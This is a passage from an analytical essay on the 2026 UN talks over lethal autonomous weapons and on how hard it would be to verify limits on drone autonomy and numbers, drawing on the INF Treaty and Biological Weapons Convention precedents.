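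In 2023 the CCW told a group of government experts to draft those elements but did not decide whether the result would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a common text. By September 2025, 42 countries considered that text good enough to start negotiating, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026, after more than ten years of talks, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

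States had the chance to start treaty negotiations based on the text at the CCW's review conference in Geneva that November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding agreement, and that 98 states supported one or were open to negotiating it. The seven countries wanted the negotiations to take one year.

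The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections. Israel also opposed binding measures, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The overnight talks ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, with Russia still refusing to give way (Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian).

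The conference adopted a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. It uses that word because some governments objected to "negotiate", conference president Julien Thöni explains in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). States will decide whether the instrument is binding only after it has been drafted. Thöni wants the drafters to determine which weapons the law prohibits entirely and which it allows under rules. He and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it watered down.

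The campaigners have the better case, because the same countries can block a binding text in 2028 as they did in 2026. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, had urged the conference to start negotiations because the risks would be much harder to contain once armies had widely deployed these weapons. Both sides in Ukraine will have had two more years to deploy them before the drafting ends.

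The CCW last banned a kind of weapon in 1995, when it prohibited lasers designed to blind people. Armies did not yet depend on these lasers, so they lost little. A state at war would lose much more by renouncing autonomous drones, which are useful against jamming and reduce the need for trained pilots.

A majority could leave the CCW and write its own treaty, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and five members on NATO's eastern side (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) have since decided to leave it because they fear Russia. Four of those five also abstained in the 2024 United Nations vote on autonomous weapons, as did Ukraine (Human Rights Watch, 2024). A treaty without the main producers could still make autonomous weapons less respectable and put pressure on companies that sell them, but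 it would have the least influence on the states most likely to fight with them.

### What inspectors could check

Any agreement to limit end-to-end automation would have to cover more than the drone that picks a target. Inspectors could monitor some stages much more easily than others.

| Stage | What outsiders can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | Pits, waste ponds, trucks, heat | Who receives the metal |
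| Power stations | Capacity, fuel deliveries, heat | What the electricity is for |
| Chip plants | A few large sites, purchases of lithography machines | What the finished chips will run |
| Weapons factories | Large plants, traffic at the gates, explosive deliveries | Small workshops, civilian plants ready to convert |
| Stored weapons | Ships, aircraft, large missiles | Small drones in ordinary containers |
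| Targeting software | Wreckage and strike records | A new version installed after the inspection |

Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Dasdan compares AI governance with past arms control on eight dimensions and finds that conditions are worse for AI on most of them. He also scores AI as harder to coordinate on than climate change or nuclear weapons. The scores are his own judgments, so his ranking is less informative than the practical difficulty of checking software.

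Two countries could agree that a person must approve every drone strike, but compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors could visit a base, read the program in each drone and confirm that it waits for an operator. The next morning, a technician could load a version that does not wait. The update might take an hour, and the drones would look the same. Keeping inspectors at the base would help only if the country had no other place to load software.

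Engineers have proposed ways to make cheating harder. A drone could carry a sealed chip that arms the warhead only after receiving an operator's coded signature, and the chip could store each signature for inspectors to read. But an owner could build other drones without the chip, and a drone destroyed on impact rarely leaves a readable record. A signature also would not show that the operator had examined the target rather than just clicked through a list.

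AI might improve inspections of physical sites. Software can already compare satellite images of thousands of mines and factories, and Rendall and colleagues expect more advanced systems to help monitor agreements. Those systems could spot a new explosives plant within days, but they could not detect a drone's internal settings.

### A missile treaty and a ban on germ weapons

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the middle of 1991. Because the treaty banned the whole class, a single missile found anywhere would prove a violation, and inspectors didn't have to check each side's total against a permitted number.

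The Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that partly resembled one banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, so American inspectors lived next to the plant. They watched the gate, measured the containers that came out and could X-ray them, but had no right to wander around inside. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement worked for years, although the treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

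The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its germ-weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organization that claimed to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not understand the size of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

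The two cases differed in more than inspection. By 1987 both leaders wanted to get rid of the missiles, and a missile has no civilian use. A fermentation tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and an inspector who finds it clean today learns little about what was in it last month. Targeting software resembles the tank but is probably even easier to hide, because a handful of programmers, rather than a workforce of thousands, could remove a request for human approval.

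### Limits on numbers or limits on autonomy

Limits on production would be easier to check than limits on autonomy, at least for large weapons. Making a million extra drones takes many buildings, workers or robots, and truckloads of parts, and each is a chance to be caught. Suppose a state hides production in 20 workshops, and spies have a 10 per cent chance of finding any one of them in a year. The chance that they find at least one is

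1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 per cent

If the state cheats by writing new software in a single office instead, the chance is 10 per cent on the same assumption.

Cheating on autonomy limits would also give a country an advantage faster than cheating on drone numbers. Suppose a country has a million drones, the agreed maximum, and 20,000 pilots who can each fly five at once. It can have 100,000 in the air. Secretly building 10 per cent more drones would not raise that number, but if the country removed the need for pilots, it could launch the whole million, provided it had enough launch sites. An opponent might not discover the change until the attack.

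A numerical limit would nonetheless work poorly for small drones. Ukraine already builds millions a year in dispersed workshops, which inspectors would struggle to find. Civilian factories could also switch to making military drones, so a country might respect the limit for years and then exceed it in weeks. This would become easier as robots spread through the economy. There would be a clear arms control case for a treaty that capped civilian robots as well, but it would be very hard to persuade governments that expected to get rich from those robots.

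It might make more sense to limit items that drone forces need and few plants produce, such as military explosives or solid rocket motors. But military explosives have civilian substitutes. A million drones with 18-kilogram warheads would need 18,000 tonnes of explosive, while American mines and quarries use roughly two million tonnes of blasting explosive a year. Blasting explosive is weaker for its weight, but a state short of military explosives could use it. Long-range missiles would be easier to limit because they need special motors and guidance and years of visible tests.

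In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring thorough enough to reveal cheating often reveals enough to help an enemy attack. For example, inspectors who learn where a country makes all its explosives also learn which sites to bomb first. The gate at Votkinsk was a compromise, because inspectors could count what left the plant without studying what was inside. A similar gate could work at a missile factory or a large drone plant, but small workshops would need too many gates, and gates can't monitor software.

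A rule on autonomy could still be useful where officials fear courts, journalists or their own officers, even if inspectors could not enforce it in advance. It would also let other states name a violator after an attack, when evidence may be left on the ground, as it was in Zaporizhzhia.
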